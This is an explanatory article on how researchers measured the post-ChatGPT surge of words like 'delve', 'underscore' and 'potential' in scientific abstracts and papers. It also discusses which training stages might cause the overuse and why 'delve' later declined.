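# The overuse of "delve" and similar words in text since ChatGPT: how it was measured and what causes it

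## What is the overuse of "delve", and how was it noticed?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT use certain English words much more often than people do in the same kind of text. The best known is "delve", and others include "intricate", "underscore", "showcasing" and "meticulously". These words suddenly became more frequent in scientific papers after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The rise of "delve" is harder to explain than a jump in "omicron", which the pandemic fully accounts for. "Delve" is a style word, meaning that it reflects how a sentence is written rather than its subject, and no discovery or world event gave authors a new need for it.

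The first widely read counts appeared on social media. On 30 March 2024, Jeremy Nguyen asked on X, "Are medical studies being written with ChatGPT?", and posted a count of "delve" in PubMed, a public index of biomedical papers. The Decoder's *Statistics on an empty phrase show possible impact of ChatGPT on science* reported that the word appeared four times as often in 2023 as in 2022. Patrick Koppenburg posted on the same theme on 1 April, and Philip Shapira wrote a piece titled "Delving into 'delve'". *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) reports that OpenAI had acknowledged by 8 April that its chatbot overuses some words.

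Journalists soon repeated the search. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Have Thoroughly Infiltrated Scientific Publishing* reported 349 uses of "delve" in PubMed in 2020, 2,847 in 2023, and already 2,630 partway through 2024. The Decoder pointed out at the time that Nguyen's graph showed the word becoming more common before 2023, so ChatGPT could not fully explain the increase.

Andrew Gray, a librarian at University College London, studied a different set of words in *ChatGPT "contamination"* (2024). He gathered his data between 18 and 22 March 2024, before Nguyen's post, and "delve" was not on his list. He took the twelve adjectives and twelve adverbs that stood out most in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024), in which Weixin Liang and colleagues examined peer reviews for AI conferences and found signs that chatbots had substantially modified some of them. He added twelve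 neutral control words, such as "blue", "after" and "conclusion", and searched for all of them in Dimensions, a database that holds the full text of most of the articles it lists.

In 2023, as in earlier years, the use of most control words changed by less than 5 percent. Among the other words, the share of articles containing "meticulously" rose by 137 percent in one year, "intricate" by 117 percent, "commendable" by 83 percent and "meticulous" by 59 percent. The number of papers containing "intricate" went from around 50,000 a year to well over 100,000. But nine of the twelve adverbs stayed within their normal range, which Gray attributes to reviews being expected to praise or criticise much more than papers are.

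Pairs of marker words increased more sharply than single words, and Gray based his lower estimate on them. In 2022, 93,002 articles contained at least two of his ten strongest markers. The steepest growth for such pairs in any earlier year had been about 11 percent, so he used that rate to project 103,232 articles for 2023. The actual number was 163,746. The surplus of roughly 60,500 was a little over 1 percent of the year's articles, and he offered it as a first estimate of how many had passed through a chatbot. In *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025), Gray put the figure for 2024 above 10 percent. The method works only on totals, because people also use words like "intricate" and chatbot-assisted papers may contain none of the markers.

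### Two ways of counting a word

Gray counted the articles that contained a given word, while Juzek and Ward counted how many times the word occurred. Both methods are sensible, but their results can't be compared directly, and mixing them causes a lot of confusion about how much the word's use increased.

The document share is the percentage of documents that contain the word at least once. The rate per million is the number of times the word occurs per million words in the collection. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Suppose 1,000 abstracts of 200 words each are published every year, for a total of 200,000 words a year. If ten abstracts use "delve" four times each in the first year, the document share is 1 percent and the rate is 200 per million. If twenty abstracts use it once each in the second year, the document share doubles to 2 percent, but the rate halves to 100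 per million.

The share of documents containing a word also depends on how long the documents are. Suppose a word always occurs at random 50 times per million words. About 18 percent of 4,000-word papers will contain it, and about 33 percent of 8,000-word papers, so the share rises if papers get longer. In *Delving into the Utilisation of ChatGPT in Scientific Publications in Astronomy*, Astarita, Kruk and colleagues (2024) searched about a million astronomy papers for words that ChatGPT favours. They name this effect as a limitation of their counts and use randomly chosen control words to offset it. Gray's colour words serve the same purpose. "Blue", which chatbots aren't suspected of favouring, appeared in 11.7 percent of his articles in 2015 and 14.5 percent in 2023. Wording may have changed slowly over that time, or Dimensions may have come to hold more full text.

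The rate per million words is less sensitive to document length than the document share, but more sensitive to a few documents that repeat a word. The document share is therefore the more natural measure for estimating how many papers were written or edited with a chatbot, since it counts a paper only once however often the word appears in it. The rate is better for comparing a model's writing with people's, because repetition is part of what one wants to measure.

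The measured increase also depends on which forms are counted together. Juzek and Ward treat each form separately, and in PubMed abstracts "delves" rose from 0.21 occurrences per million in 2020 to 14.38 in 2024, a factor of 68. Including "delve", "delved" and "delving" gives a rise from about 1 to about 28 per million, a factor of 27. PubMed's search box combines the forms and returns the number of records rather than occurrences, so the "uses" in press reports are most likely documents.

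The linguist Mark Liberman pointed out in July 2024, in Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, that a word can become many times more common and still be rare. He found that records with some form of "delve" rose from 35 to 591 per 100,000 between 2022 and 2024, nearly seventeenfold. Even if a chatbot had produced all of them, "delve" alone would be evidence about fewer than six papers in a thousand. Claims about a larger share of papers have to use many words together, or common ones such as "crucial", as the systematic PubMed studies did.

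### The stages of training

A language model like the one behind ChatGPT goes through several rounds of training, and it could start overusing "delve" in any of them.

Training begins with a very large collection of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and after each prediction the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The result is a base model, which continues text in the style of its training text and doesn't particularly tend to answer questions. At this stage, how often the model uses a word depends on the collection. If the collection leans towards some kind of writing that uses "delve" often, the base model will use it often too. This will look like overuse to anyone who compares its output with biomedical abstracts, although the model is accurately reproducing the patterns in its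 training text.

The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate the answers. The model still learns by predicting text, but from a much smaller and more uniform set. It can pick up the taste of whoever wrote the answers, or the habits of another chatbot if one wrote them.

The last stage is preference tuning, in which the model learns from judgements of which of two answers is better. The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it to turn the base model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People compared several outputs for the same prompt, and the developers used these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model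 scored them, and reinforcement learning made the language model more likely to produce answers that scored well.

That arrangement can favor a word in more than one way. The raters may like answers that contain it. Juzek and Ward think this plausible for raters who are underpaid and in a hurry, since spotting an impressive word is quicker than judging the content. Or the word may tend to occur in answers that raters prefer for other reasons, in which case the reward model may learn to treat it as a sign of quality and reward it wherever it appears. The final step of reinforcement learning may then turn a slight preference into a strong one, and a later section explains the mathematics.

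Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model without a reward model. It uses pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. This can make a word more common if the word appears more often in the preferred answers, even when the pairs don't reflect anyone's preference for a style. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a recent open model, applies DPO after SFT to pairs with a clear gap in capability between the two answers, in order to improve the model's reasoning. A style word could still become more common if the more capable answers happen to contain more of it.

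A tuned model is one that has been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and usually preference tuning. Scientists who pasted drafts into ChatGPT were using a tuned model.

Juzek and Ward also list possible causes outside this sequence: the model's architecture, the algorithm that splits text into tokens, the settings that control how randomly the model picks its next word, and the prompt. The prompt could matter because a request for scientific prose may elicit words that the model associates with science. Several of these causes may act at once.

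### Two separate questions

When "delve" jumps in a collection of papers, model-processed text, meaning text that a language model wrote, rewrote or edited, may explain only part of the jump. Liberman found "delve" gaining on "explore" in PubMed since 2009, and gaining in general American English since the 1940s. Juzek and Ward report that almost all of their 21 words were rising before ChatGPT existed. The mix of sources in a collection can also change. In Language Log's *The evolving PubMed landscape*, Liberman listed sources that contain "delve" and whose share of PubMed had grown quickly. StatPearls, for example, went from 54 to 1,004 of every 100,000 records between 2022 and 2024. He concluded that other factors were also involved, without rejecting the chatbot explanation. People may also have picked the word up from reading chatbot prose and now type it unaided. These alternatives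 probably explain only part of the jump, since slow trends don't fit a word that multiplies within two years, but any estimate of how much text was model-processed has to account for them.

The other question concerns the models. Which stage of training made them overuse the word?

How much of the increase in "delves" came from ChatGPT is a separate question from why ChatGPT overuses the word. Suppose every author in PubMed handed over all drafts and chat logs, and every "delves" above the earlier trend turned out to have come from ChatGPT. We would know that ChatGPT accounted for 100 percent of the excess, but not what in its training caused it. Those authors used ChatGPT after it had been trained, so the logs would look the same whether "delves" came from the original text collection, the example answers or the raters.

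Juzek and Ward had ChatGPT-3.5 summarise 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and then write new abstracts from the summaries. "Delves" occurred 183 times per million words in the new abstracts, compared with 0.21 in PubMed abstracts from 2020. This clearly shows that the tuned model overuses the word, but it doesn't explain why. Liberman wondered why ChatGPT would favour "delve" over "probe", "seek" or "sift", and guessed that it had to do with the people hired for RLHF.

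Many writers share that guess. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026), a paper on another chatbot mannerism (the sentence that corrects itself for emphasis), calls RLHF "probably the decisive" source of the habit, but concedes that this is an inference and that Juzek and Ward had left the cause of the word overuse open. Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared a base model with its tuned version and treated learning from human preferences as the most plausible source of the difference, partly because SFT is not known to cause word overuse. That reason seems weaker since *The One-Word Census* (2026), which tested open models after each stage of training. In one model, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among 105 other models rose from 23 to 54 percent. The jump came with SFT, and the later stages changed little. Converging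 on the same short answers is different from overusing "delve" in an abstract, so this doesn't settle the matter, but it does mean that a difference between a base model and a tuned one can't simply be attributed to preference tuning. Separating the effects of SFT and preference tuning requires copies of the same model saved after each stage, which no outside researcher has for ChatGPT.

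## How large were the jumps in scientific papers?

Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so comparing two years mixes the jump with growth that would have happened anyway. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, separated the two with a method from studies of excess mortality, which estimate how many people a pandemic killed by comparing the deaths in a year with the number expected from earlier years. Kobak and colleagues made the same comparison for words in PubMed abstracts. Gray had worked from a short list, but they covered nearly the whole vocabulary, which also let them check whether similar jumps happen in ordinary years.

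### Calculating the excess

The team downloaded PubMed as it stood at the end of 2024 and kept the 15.1 million complete English abstracts of papers published since 2010. Many records contain text that isn't part of the abstract, such as a copyright notice or instructions for citing the article. If a journal starts adding a notice in a certain year, the words in it seem to have suddenly become popular. The team wrote more than 100 search patterns to find and delete such text, which changed 286,744 abstracts.

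Next they built a table with a row for each abstract and a column for each word. Each cell records whether the abstract contains the word, not how often. The table covers 273,112 words of at least four letters, with separate columns for "delve" and "delves". A word's frequency in a given year, p, is the share of that year's abstracts that contain it. For 2024 they analysed the 26,657 words that appeared in more than one abstract in 10,000 in both 2023 and 2024.

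The expected frequency, q, is the share of abstracts that would contain the word if its earlier trend had continued. For a year Y, Kobak and colleagues calculated it from the frequencies two and three years before:

q = p(Y−2) + 2 · max(p(Y−2) − p(Y−3), 0)

For 2024, q is the 2022 frequency plus twice the increase from 2021 to 2022, because 2024 is two years after 2022. If the word became less common between 2021 and 2022, the "max" term is zero and q equals the 2022 frequency. The team left out the 2023 data because chatbots could already have affected it.

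They then compared p with q using the excess ratio, r = p/q, and the excess gap, δ = p − q.

Suppose a rare word appears in 10 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2021 and in 12 in 2022. It gained 2 in a year, so the expected figure for 2024 is 12 + 2 × 2 = 16. If it appears in 80 instead, then r = 80/16 = 5, and δ is 64 in 10,000, or 0.0064. Suppose a common word appears in 1,000 of every 10,000 abstracts in 2021 and in 1,100 in 2022, which makes the expected figure 1,300. If it appears in 1,800 instead, r is only about 1.4, but δ is 500 in 10,000, or 0.05. The common word's excess over the expected figure is almost eight times the rare word's, even though its ratio is much smaller.

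The ratio r is useful for finding sudden changes in rare words, and δ for finding them in common words. A rare word can't have a large δ, because δ can't exceed p. Even if the rare word in the example had not existed before 2024, its δ would be only 0.008. A common word can't have a large r, because a word expected in half of all abstracts can at most double in frequency.

Kobak and colleagues called something an excess word if it passed a threshold on either measure. One threshold was δ > 0.01. The other was a minimum for r that gets lower as words get more common:

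log₁₀ r > (log₁₀ 2 / 4) · |log₁₀ p|

The threshold for r is therefore 2 for a word that appears in one abstract in 10,000, and about 1.4 for a word that appears in one in 100. The team chose the thresholds so that most words fell well below them in pre-pandemic years.

### The words that jumped

In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28.0 times as many abstracts as the earlier trend predicted. This excess ratio was 13.8 for "underscores" and 10.7 for "showcasing". Among common words, "potential" had the largest gap between actual and predicted frequency (δ = 0.052, or 5.2 percentage points), followed by "findings" at 0.041 and "crucial" at 0.037.

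The common words got much less attention in the press, but the increase in their use affected far more papers. All forms of "delve" together gained only about half a percentage point in Liberman's counts, while "potential", a word few readers would find odd, exceeded its expected frequency by 5.2 points. PubMed adds about 1.5 million papers a year, so nearly 80,000 more abstracts contained "potential" than expected.

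The team found 454 excess words in 2024 and classed 379 of them as style words, of which 66 percent were verbs and 14 percent were adjectives. Another version of the paper, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2025), lists the 291 style words that appeared in fewer than 2 percent of abstracts. These include expected words such as "meticulously", "groundbreaking" and "seamlessly", but also plain ones such as "typically", "examines" and "hold".

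PubMed covers only biomedicine and related fields. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2025) tracked twelve words in six databases covering many more subjects. In Scopus, one of the six, Kousha and Thelwall searched titles, abstracts and keywords. They counted all forms of a word together and didn't subtract an earlier trend. The table below combines some of their Scopus figures with those for PubMed. "Listed" means that Kobak and colleagues include the word in their list of excess style words without printing its r or δ, and a dash means that the source gives no figure.

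| Word | Kobak and colleagues: excess in PubMed abstracts, 2024 | Juzek and Ward: uses per million words in PubMed abstracts, 2020 and 2024 | Kousha and Thelwall: share of Scopus records, all forms, 2022 and 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| delve | r = 28.0 ("delves") | 0.21 → 14.38 ("delves") | 0.07% → 1.05% |
| underscore | r = 13.8 ("underscores") | 4.50 → 45.19 ("underscores") | 0.25% → 2.87% |
| showcase | r = 10.7 ("showcasing") | 0.59 → 8.79 ("showcasing") | 0.20% → 0.99% |
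| intricate | listed | 6.22 → 44.22 | 0.14% → 1.20% |
| meticulous | listed | – | 0.06% → 0.45% |
| pivotal | listed | – | 0.40% → 1.62% |
| realm | listed | 2.25 → 10.85 | – |
| potential | δ = 0.052 | – | – |
| findings | δ = 0.041 | – | – |
| crucial | δ = 0.037 | – | – |
| tapestry | not listed | – | – |

Whether "delve" or "intricate" jumped more depends on the measure. In Scopus, the use of "delve" grew about fifteenfold in two years, while the use of "intricate" grew about eightfold. But "intricate" was more common to begin with. It gained slightly more in percentage points, and by 2024 it appeared in slightly more records than "delve".

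"Tapestry" is often listed as a chatbot word, and *Delving Into PubMed Records* (Matsui, 2025) names it among the words whose use had increased markedly by 2024 relative to their own history since 2000. A word with such an increase would normally pass the threshold for r, so "tapestry" is probably missing from the list because it was too rare. The analysis only included words that appeared in at least one in 10,000 abstracts in both 2023 and 2024, or about 150 abstracts a year.

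Kousha and Thelwall also paired each of their words with a more traditional one of similar meaning. While "delve" rose by 1,360 percent in Scopus, "investigate" rose by 9 percent. "Underscore" rose by 1,062 percent and "highlight" by 86 percent. They took the contrast as support, though not proof, for the idea that chatbots caused the increases. The contrast is much weaker in percentage points. "Highlight" went from 5.08 to 9.43 percent of records, a larger gain than "underscore" made. The traditional word "enhance" nearly doubled, from 9.56 to 18.76 percent, while "heighten", the word it was paired with, gained less than half a point. Kobak and colleagues count "enhancing" as an excess style word. Some of the traditional words are therefore poor controls, because chatbots may have increased their use too.

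Percentage growth also complicates comparisons between fields, because those that hardly used the word before mostly rank at the top. In mathematics, the share of Scopus papers with some form of "delve" rose more than thirtyfold between 2022 and 2024, from 0.02 to 0.72 percent. Use of these words grew much more slowly in the arts and humanities, but "delve" was already more common there, and 1.67 percent of papers contained it in 2024.

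### Ebola, Zika and Covid

Single words also jumped sharply in medical papers before ChatGPT. Kobak and colleagues applied the same calculation to earlier years and found r = 9.9 for "ebola" in 2015 and r = 40.4 for "zika" in 2017. The ratio for "zika" was higher than the one for "delves" in 2024. But these words remained uncommon, and no word had a δ above 0.01 from 2013 to 2019.

That changed during Covid. From 2020 to 2022, words such as "coronavirus", "lockdown" and "pandemic" had ratios that reached more than 1,000 and gaps of up to 0.06. The expected frequencies for 2021 came from 2018 and 2019, when few medical abstracts had reason to mention lockdowns. The number of excess words rose to 190 in 2021, the highest before ChatGPT.

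Kobak and colleagues call the change in 2024 unprecedented in quality and quantity. This is true of the number and kind of words, because hundreds of words unrelated to any topic had never before become more common at once. No single jump was unprecedented in size, since the largest jumps among Covid words exceeded "delves" on r and "potential" on δ.

To check this difference in kind, the team labelled all 900 excess words from 2013 to 2024 as style words or content words, which carry subject matter. They sorted the words alphabetically and hid the year each had qualified, so that knowing a word came from 2024 wouldn't bias them towards calling it stylistic. They left doubtful cases unlabelled. The Covid vocabulary was almost entirely content words, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and content words were mostly nouns. In 2024 most of the excess words were style words, and most of those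 were verbs. Authors writing about a new disease have new things to name, but it's much harder to think of an event in medicine that would make authors write "underscores", "enhances" and "garnered" more often in papers on every subject.

Kobak and colleagues also compared the rise in style words with the effect of the pandemic on vocabulary. In 2021, the share of abstracts containing at least one of "covid", "pandemic", "coronavirus" and "sars" was 6.9 percentage points higher than expected. For style words in 2024, the excess was about twice as large, at 13.5 points, which they treat as a lower bound on the share of abstracts that language models had processed.

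### Is a two-year baseline enough?

The expected frequency for 2024 depends only on 2021 and 2022, both pandemic years, and this could distort the results.

Chance is the least worrying source of error. A rare word may happen to be unusually frequent in one of the two years, and the formula doubles the resulting error. But q can never be lower than the 2022 frequency, so chance tends to raise q and make the jump look smaller. The same limit probably makes q too high for words that were declining as the pandemic eased.

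A more serious possibility is that a word's growth was already speeding up. The formula extends a straight line, so it underestimates a word that grows by a constant percentage every year. If a word grows by 20 percent a year from a frequency of 1 in 2021, it reaches 1.2 in 2022 and 1.73 in 2024. The formula predicts 1.6 for 2024, so r is 1.08 even if chatbots had no effect. At 50 percent a year, r is 1.35. A word would have to become almost nine times as common every year to reach the 28.0 of "delves". The effect on δ is also small for a common word. If it starts in 10 percent of abstracts and grows by 10 percent a year, the error is about 0.3 percentage points.

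The pandemic could also have made other words less common. If Covid papers made up 7 percent of abstracts and rarely used a certain style word, that word would become more common as those papers disappeared, even if nobody changed how they wrote. This could raise its frequency by at most about 7 or 8 percent. For a word in a fifth of all abstracts, that is about 1.5 percentage points, well short of the 5.2 points measured for "potential". The effect may still have helped some borderline words pass the threshold.

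Matsui used a much longer baseline, 2000 to 2024. He collected 135 words and short phrases that 15 earlier studies had associated with chatbots and compared them with 84 control phrases common in medical research, such as "cohort study" and "primary outcome". For each one, he calculated how far its share of PubMed records in a given year was from its median share over the whole period, relative to how much it usually varied. By this measure, 103 of the 135 were unusually common in 2024, and "delve" ranked first. Most of the control phrases stayed within their normal range, although "further research" and "aim to" also rose.

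Matsui chose his terms partly because other researchers had reported them as rising, so it's no surprise that as a group they rose more than the controls. On average, the terms began to climb in 2020, two years before ChatGPT, and climbed much faster in 2023 and 2024. Matsui considers whether the translation service DeepL and the grammar checker Grammarly, which both spread around 2020, contributed to the early rise. He thinks their influence was probably limited, since Kobak and colleagues found no clear excess of such words in 2020 to 2022. Both findings could hold if the early rise was real but too small to pass the thresholds. The early rise is a good reason to subtract a trend, as Kobak and colleagues did, but it is too small to explain the largest jumps.

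### Counting word forms separately

The team counted "delve", "delves", "delved" and "delving" separately, so increased use of one verb can add four words to the total. This makes the gap between 2024's 454 words and 2021's 190 look larger, since verbs have several forms and a name like "remdesivir" has only one. When the team merged the forms, 343 words remained for 2024 and 180 for 2021. 2024 still ranks first, but with 1.9 times as many words as 2021 instead of 2.4 times.

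The ratio for "delves" also overstates the growth of the verb as a whole, because the other forms grew much less in Juzek and Ward's counts. Kousha and Thelwall found a fifteenfold rise in Scopus for all four forms together, which is probably closer to what most people mean by the rise of "delve", although the two studies used different databases.

### From abstracts to full texts

The jumps might have been confined to abstracts, which are only a few hundred words long and may be the part of a paper that authors are most tempted to polish. To find out, Kousha and Thelwall counted their twelve words in more than 2.4 million open-access articles from 2021 to July 2025, taken from PubMed Central, an archive of full biomedical texts. They counted only words in the main body of each article, leaving out titles, abstracts and references.

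"Underscore" rose the most. About 3 percent of articles contained some form of it in 2022, and nearly 30 percent did in 2025. The share rose from 1.1 to 27.9 percent in case reports, which describe individual patients, and from 4.2 to 44 percent in review articles. The percentages are higher for reviews partly because reviews are long, but length can't explain the growth unless articles became many times longer in three years.

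Authors also repeated "underscore" more often within an article. The share of articles that used it at least six times rose from 0.013 to 1.37 percent, which Kousha and Thelwall report as an increase of over 10,000 percent. The increase is so large mainly because almost nobody had used the word six times in a paper before. Among articles that contained the word, the geometric mean number of uses rose only from 1.22 in 2022 to 1.76 in 2025. Most of the growth came from more articles using the word, and a smaller part from repetition.

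Kousha and Thelwall then looked at which words occur together. In 2024, 37,534 articles contained a form of "delve", and 59.3 percent of them also contained "underscore", up from 7.46 percent in 2022. The share of "underscore" articles that also contained "delve" rose from 1.3 percent in 2022 to 16.1 percent in 2024. This share is lower because "underscore" is a much more common word. (The paper's conclusion gives 1.3 percent as the 2022 share of "delve" articles that contained "underscore", but the correct figure is 7.46 percent.)

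The link between the two words became much stronger, but by less than the rise from 7.46 to 59.3 percent suggests. "Underscore" spread to about a fifth of all articles in this period, so it would have appeared alongside "delve" more often even if the two words were unrelated. A fairer test compares articles that contain "underscore" with articles that don't. One can estimate from Kousha and Thelwall's figures that articles with "underscore" were a little more than twice as likely as other articles to contain "delve" in 2022, and roughly six times as likely in 2024.

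The correlation also rose for other pairs of words. Between how often an article used "underscore" and how often it used "pivotal", it rose from 0.032 to 0.449, and for "intricate" and "pivotal" it rose from 0.045 to 0.491. Pairs that include "heighten", "nuance", "bolster", "foster" or "interplay" are weaker evidence. Kousha and Thelwall chose these five words because their use had clearly jumped in 2024 and because they tended to occur alongside known chatbot words in recent Scopus records, so some of the correlation results from how the words were chosen. This doesn't apply to the other seven words, which came from earlier research.

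If each word had come into fashion separately, there would be no particular reason for the same articles to contain all of them. A chatbot that overuses all of them would produce this pattern, but so would a group of authors who share the same habits. Kousha and Thelwall say they can't distinguish text a chatbot wrote from text it edited, or either from a wider change in style.

The overlap also means that one can't add up the jumps of single words to find how many papers changed. In Scopus, the 2024 shares of the twelve words add up to 12.9 percent, but only 8.1 percent of the articles published that year contained at least one of them in the title or abstract.

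Kousha and Thelwall say "delve" suits abstracts better than full texts. They point out that its use grew more in databases of abstracts, and that few articles repeat it many times in the main text. They attribute this to abstracts having an obvious place for the word, in sentences like "This study delves into...", while writers rarely need to announce the subject again in the rest of the paper. ChatGPT seems to use the word this way. When Juzek and Ward had it write short abstracts containing some of their 21 words, well over half had "delve" in the first sentence.

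The difference in growth between Dimensions and Scopus is weaker evidence than it looks. Between 2022 and 2024, the share of papers with "delve" rose about ninefold in Dimensions, from 0.46 to 4.3 percent, and about fifteenfold in Scopus. But Dimensions includes many full texts, which were already more likely to contain the word in 2022, and this left less room for a large ratio. In 2024, both "delve" and "underscore" were about four times as common in Dimensions as in Scopus, with "underscore" in around 11 percent of papers against 2.87 percent. The lack of repetition of "delve" is better evidence. The share of articles using a word six or more times grew strongly for "underscore", "intricate" and "meticulous", while "delve" grew most among articles that used it up to five times.

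Editing may also affect how often each word appears. Kousha and Thelwall suggest that authors leave "underscore" in a draft because it sounds normal in a paper, and replace "delve" because it sounds less academic. They had no drafts to compare with the published versions, so this is a guess.

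## Why did "delve" fall again while other words kept rising?

"Delve" stopped spreading in 2024 and then fell steeply, while "underscore" and many other style words kept rising. If chatbots overuse both words and more authors use chatbots every year, both should have kept rising. This difference matters when estimating chatbot use from word counts, because a falling count could mean that fewer papers are written or edited with chatbots, or that those papers no longer contain the word.

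### Words that surged, reversed or declined

Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, looked for all three patterns in the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The computer science, mathematics and physics papers came from arXiv, where researchers post papers, often before a journal accepts them. The health and life sciences papers came from PubMed Central. The team took the 20,000 most common English words and combined the forms of each, counting "delve" and "delves" as one lemma, which left 14,484 lemmas.

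For each lemma they calculated the rate per million words in every year and fitted a line that can change its slope in 2022:

rate = β₀ + β₁ · (year − 2015) + β₂ · max(0, year − 2022)

Here β₁ is the yearly change up to 2022, and β₂ is how much that change differs afterwards. If β₂ is zero, the word continued on its earlier path. Unlike r and δ, which compare one year with its expected value, β₂ describes a change in slope across the whole series. This model is a simple interrupted time series, a design discussed in a later section.

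| Pattern after 2022 | Lemmas | The five with the largest relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Surge | 796 | underscore, emphasize, establish, exhibit, emerge |
| Rise and drop | 71 | delve, realm, endeavor, signify, intricate |
| Decline | 199 | good, show, happen, bigger, kind |

The other 93 percent of lemmas showed none of these patterns. "Delve" was nearly absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and dropped sharply in 2025.

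Some words have to decline when others surge, because rates per million are shares of a fixed total. *Exploring the Structure of AI-Induced Language Change in Scientific English* (2025) found that most groups of synonyms moved in the same direction, so rising words did not generally replace their own synonyms. That agrees with the earlier finding that "highlight" grew along with "underscore". The losses were among plainer words. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) likewise found broad, neutral expressions giving way to more formal and specialised ones. In that study, 13 percent of 71,993 words changed significantly in frequency, and 55 percent of those rose, a much more even split than the four-to-one ratio of gains to losses in the study by Bekkerman and colleagues. Some of the changes reflected new research topics, such as the fall of "embedding" and the rise of "prompt"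 in machine learning.

Computer science showed the largest changes and an especially marked rise and drop. The health and life sciences showed comparable shifts from a higher starting level, physics showed smaller ones, and mathematics changed least. Bekkerman and colleagues attribute this order to computer scientists adopting the tools early and to formal notation leaving mathematicians less room for style. The strong reversal in computer science doesn't help to explain why "delve" fell, because computer scientists were probably among the first to switch to newer models and also among the first to read that "delve" is a sign of chatbot-written text.

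The team also checked whether the surge was confined to abstracts. In the arXiv papers, 20 surge words together rose from 0.240 percent of all words in abstracts in 2015 to 0.548 percent in 2025, or from about one in every two 200-word abstracts to about one in each. In the body of the papers, they rose from 0.110 to 0.254 percent. The team picked these words because they had risen, and part of the growth came before ChatGPT, so the increase itself is less informative than the comparison between the two parts of a paper. Throughout the eleven years, the words were between 2.11 and 2.21 times as common in abstracts as in the body. Authors who use chatbots therefore don't seem to use them only on the abstract.

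Bekkerman and colleagues tested 14,484 lemmas, and 7 percent of them changed. They call the affected vocabulary negligibly small, comparing its size of about a thousand words with the dozens of millions of unique words in the papers. The tested lemmas are a fairer comparison, because most of those millions of words are extremely rare and the team never tested them.

### How many of these changes could be chance?

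Running 14,484 tests would produce some "significant" breaks by chance even if nothing happened in 2022. There would be about 724 at the usual 5 percent threshold, 145 at 1 percent, and 14 at 0.1 percent. Most of the study's 1,066 affected lemmas could therefore be accidents if it used the 5 percent threshold, but almost none could be if it used 0.1 percent.

The paper states no significance threshold for the lemma tests and describes no correction for their number, although it does correct its other tests. For measures such as average paper length, which it tests once in each of the five disciplines, it divides the 5 percent threshold by five. The same correction for 14,484 lemmas would lower the threshold to about 0.0000035. With only eleven yearly values per lemma, the estimated bend would then have to be more than 11 times its standard error, compared with 2.3 times at the 5 percent level,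 and few real changes would pass. A common, less strict alternative is to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the reported results.

The study must have used a threshold stricter than 5 percent, or some additional condition such as a minimum size of change, because it reports only 199 declines. Chance should produce as many upward bends as downward ones, so a plain 5 percent test would yield about 362 of each. If the threshold was 1 percent, chance would account for about 72 of the 796 surges (9 percent) and about 72 of the 199 declines (36 percent), which would make the list of declines much less reliable than the list of surges.

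This calculation is probably too favorable, because it assumes that a word's rate would otherwise follow a straight line with independent errors. Many words don't follow one. For example, a term that became more common during the pandemic and then less common can show a bend in 2022 that has nothing to do with chatbots. Bekkerman and colleagues repeated their test for the variety of topics in papers, placing the break in each year from 2017 to 2021, and found no significant change. Doing the same for the lemmas would show how many of them also break in years before ChatGPT appeared.

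The rise-and-drop group needs even more caution. A line that bends only once can't follow a word up to a peak in 2024 and down again, so the team must have used another rule to find these 71 lemmas, but the paper doesn't give it. For a word that peaked in 2024, the drop is also based on only one yearly value, for 2025. These problems don't cast doubt on the best-known words, because other researchers had found "underscore" rising sharply in separate collections, and monthly counts independently show the fall of "delve".

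### Newer models or warier authors

"Delve" may have fallen because developers replaced the early models with ones that use the word less, or because authors learned that it looks like chatbot prose and started to remove it. Bekkerman and colleagues think the pattern fits both explanations.

If newer models caused the fall, it should begin some time after one of them comes out, because people need time to switch to it and finish their papers. Later models should use "delve" less than earlier ones when they rewrite the same text. Words that nobody has complained about should also change direction, and some that had been falling should start to rise, because a new model can use a word more than its predecessor did.

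If authors caused the fall in "delve" by removing it from their drafts, the fall should begin soon after the word became notorious, regardless of any changes developers made to the models. Models could still produce "delve" as often as before, but authors would delete it before submitting their papers. Words without a bad reputation should keep rising, since authors have no reason to remove them.

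The explanations may also be linked, because public jokes about "delve" could have influenced AI developers as well as authors. By April 2024 OpenAI had acknowledged that its chatbot overused some words, and it may then have trained later models to avoid them.

### When did the fall begin?

Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words month by month in the abstracts of 1.29 million arXiv papers from 2018 to 2024. They tracked two sets of words that Weixin Liang and colleagues had singled out in the spring of 2024. The first set, from the study of peer reviews that Gray had drawn on, was "commendable", "innovative", "meticulous", "intricate", "notable" and "versatile". The second, from a study of scientific papers, was "pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing". The average frequency of each set began to fall in April 2024, just after Nguyen posted his graph of "delve"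 on 30 March. "Delve" and "showcasing" were most common from January to March that year.

Christoph Leiter and colleagues had also noticed the decline and attributed it to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Geng and Trotta object that the decline began too early for GPT-4o to have caused it. A new model's word choices would have taken time to appear in finished papers, whereas an author who has just read about "delve" can delete it from an abstract minutes before submitting.

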